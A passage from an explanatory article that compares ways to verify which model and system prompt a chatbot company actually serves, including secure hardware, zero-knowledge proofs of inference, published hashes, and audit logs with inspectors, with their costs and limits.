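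The measurement in the signed report also won't include the system prompt if the software fetches the prompt from an ordinary database after launch. And the code that identifies a secret program is meaningless until someone trustworthy has read the program. Cai and colleagues therefore want the serving software to be open source, which a company could do without publishing its weights.

Companies have their own reasons to install such checks. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that the checks guard a model against insiders and tampering. An employee who slipped an instruction into Grok's prompt at night would have changed any measurement that covered the prompt.

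### Proofs that keep the weights secret

With a zero-knowledge proof, users don't have to trust the chip maker. The company publishes a commitment to its weights, which works much like a hash. It then sends an answer along with a proof that the committed weights produced that answer from a given input. The user's computer checks the proof, which doesn't reveal the weights.

To build one, the company's software writes the model's calculation as an enormous set of equations between whole numbers and commits to all the intermediate results. It then combines the equations into polynomials, which the checker tests at random points. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so a false calculation almost always shows:

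P(a false equation passes one test) ≤ d ÷ number of possible points

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) draws most of the points from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities and calculates an error probability of 2⁻¹⁰³ for the proof's interactive steps, so nobody will get a false answer through by luck.

The difficulty with zero-knowledge proofs has been speed. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a 2025 figure of 150 seconds per token on one processor core for an 8-billion-weight Llama model. *NanoZK* (March 2026) still gave only an estimated time for a model the size of GPT-2, which dates from 2019. Three systems from November 2026 go much further in at least some respects.

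| System | Model | Time to make a proof | Size of proof | Time to check | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion weights) | About 110 tokens a second | 18.78 MB | 17 to 21 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | About 135 MB | 19 seconds | No |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B | 450 seconds for a spot check | 8 MB | About 10 milliseconds | Designed to, but one proof of this is unfinished |

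Anthropic built FlashProve with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), it is meant to catch a routing service that substitutes another model, or an attacker who alters the text on its way to the user. Proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary use of the model, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). The company also spends about 39 minutes preparing a commitment that covers roughly 16 million requests. Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long to produce as the answers, and cost about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens.

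These costs rule out proving every free chatbot answer, but a company could prove a random sample. At 72 times the cost of producing an answer, proving one answer in a thousand would add about 7% to its computing bill (72 ÷ 1,000). The company would have to commit to all its answers before learning which ones it must prove.

The proofs also fall short of showing that a particular model wrote a particular reply. By default, FlashProve proves only one token, the most likely next one. Solberg points out that it doesn't check the random choice of words, and that a reply cut short would pass as a complete one. Sable covers every token, the random choices and the stopping point. But each Sable proof reveals a little about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model entirely, so for now Sable suits auditors of open models.

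Both systems produce proofs for a whole-number version of the model, because ordinary chatbot arithmetic rounds differently from one machine to another. For Qwen2.5-32B, Sable's version and the usual one had the same most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. For its proofs to cover the model people use, a company would have to serve the whole-number version to the public.

Song keeps the ordinary arithmetic and checks random parts of it within a tolerance. Its commitment covers the weights, the hidden prompts and the rule for choosing words, as a disclosure rule would need. But at the default setting, a company could replace almost half the tokens in every response and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% takes about 6.6 times as much proving. The defaults are meant to catch companies that save money by running a cheaper model, and under either limit a company could still add a sentence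 praising a minister.

Proofs could also help people who rent computers to run open models. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes a method that lets someone use the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 with 179 MB of storage instead of 140 GB. The method is meant to prevent the owner of the rented machine from reading a dissident's questions or altering the replies without being detected.

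### Memory, experiments and outside filters

A proof that covers only the weights and the system prompt omits much of what shapes an answer. Memory notes differ for every user, so no published code can match the full text the model receives. The company could commit to the rules for inserting notes and show each user their own notes. Those rules would then have to include any instruction that applied only to users who seemed to be undecided voters.

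Frequent updates are a smaller problem for commitments than for statistical tests. A new prompt needs only a new hash, and even 39 minutes of preparation is short compared with the weeks it takes to train a model. Someone running a statistical test has to collect new answers after each update, and may not know that an update has happened.

Companies also try out changes on a small share of users, and outside testers would probably miss a slant that appeared only in such an experiment. Signed reports and proofs work better here because each user can check their own answer against the public list of versions. However, the check has to run in software the company doesn't control, because the company's own app could tell every user that the check had passed even when it hadn't.

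Filters are harder to check. Song leaves external classifiers out of the first version, though a company could commit to them as separate models. If a filter sends election questions to a weaker model, a proof would show which model answered but not why. If a search tool returns pages from only one side of a dispute, the proof would confirm only that the model read them. None of these checks can find a hidden aim in the genuine weights, even if the company published those weights and proved it uses them.

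### Logs and inspectors

A law could instead require companies to keep records and let inspectors examine them. For each answer, the log would record the versions of the model and prompt, the filters that acted, the pages retrieved, the memory notes used and any experiment the user was in. The company would publish a hash of the log every day, so that it couldn't alter the entries before an inspection without being detected.

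Inspectors could then pick entries at random and have the company run them again. If 1% of the entries were false and rerunning always exposed them, 300 checks would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Rerunning the model isn't a simple check, because the same model can produce different text on different machines. When Cai and colleagues put 100 questions to commercial services and to their own copies of the models, the outputs never matched exactly, even with random word choice turned off. Song notes that methods based on rerunning work when the checker has the weights, the full input and the random numbers. Song rejects these methods for the public, who have none of the three, but an inspector on the company's premises could have them all.

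| Check | A secret line in the prompt | A slant shown to a few users | Whom outsiders must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical comparison | Often found, given a reference copy | Usually missed | Whoever supplies the reference copy |
| Published hashes | Found only if the real prompt leaks | Missed | Nobody, if others keep copies |
| Secure hardware | Found if the measurement includes the prompt | Found if those users check | The chip maker and whoever reviewed the software |
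| Zero-knowledge proof | Found if the commitment includes the prompt | Found if those users check | The authors of the checking software |
| Logs and inspection | Found if the log is complete | Found if the sample includes those users | The inspectors |

Inspection is the only method here that covers the whole product, including its filters and experiments, and inspectors can ask staff why they made a change. It also works now, for models of any size on any chip. Its weakness is that a company could leave slanted answers out of the log, although lying in a compulsory record carries penalties and several employees would probably know. If the chatbot gave each user a signed code as a receipt for every answer, a user whose code was missing from the log could prove that the company had left something out.

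The logs could also be misused, because they would contain what millions of people asked about politics. An inspector who answered to the government could use them to identify its critics. Companies could remove names and keep the logs on their own computers, but a long conversation often reveals who wrote it. A safer rule would let inspectors read only conversations that users had volunteered, as participants did in Princeton's audit of ChatGPT. The sample would be less representative, and inspectors would miss a slant aimed at people who never volunteer.
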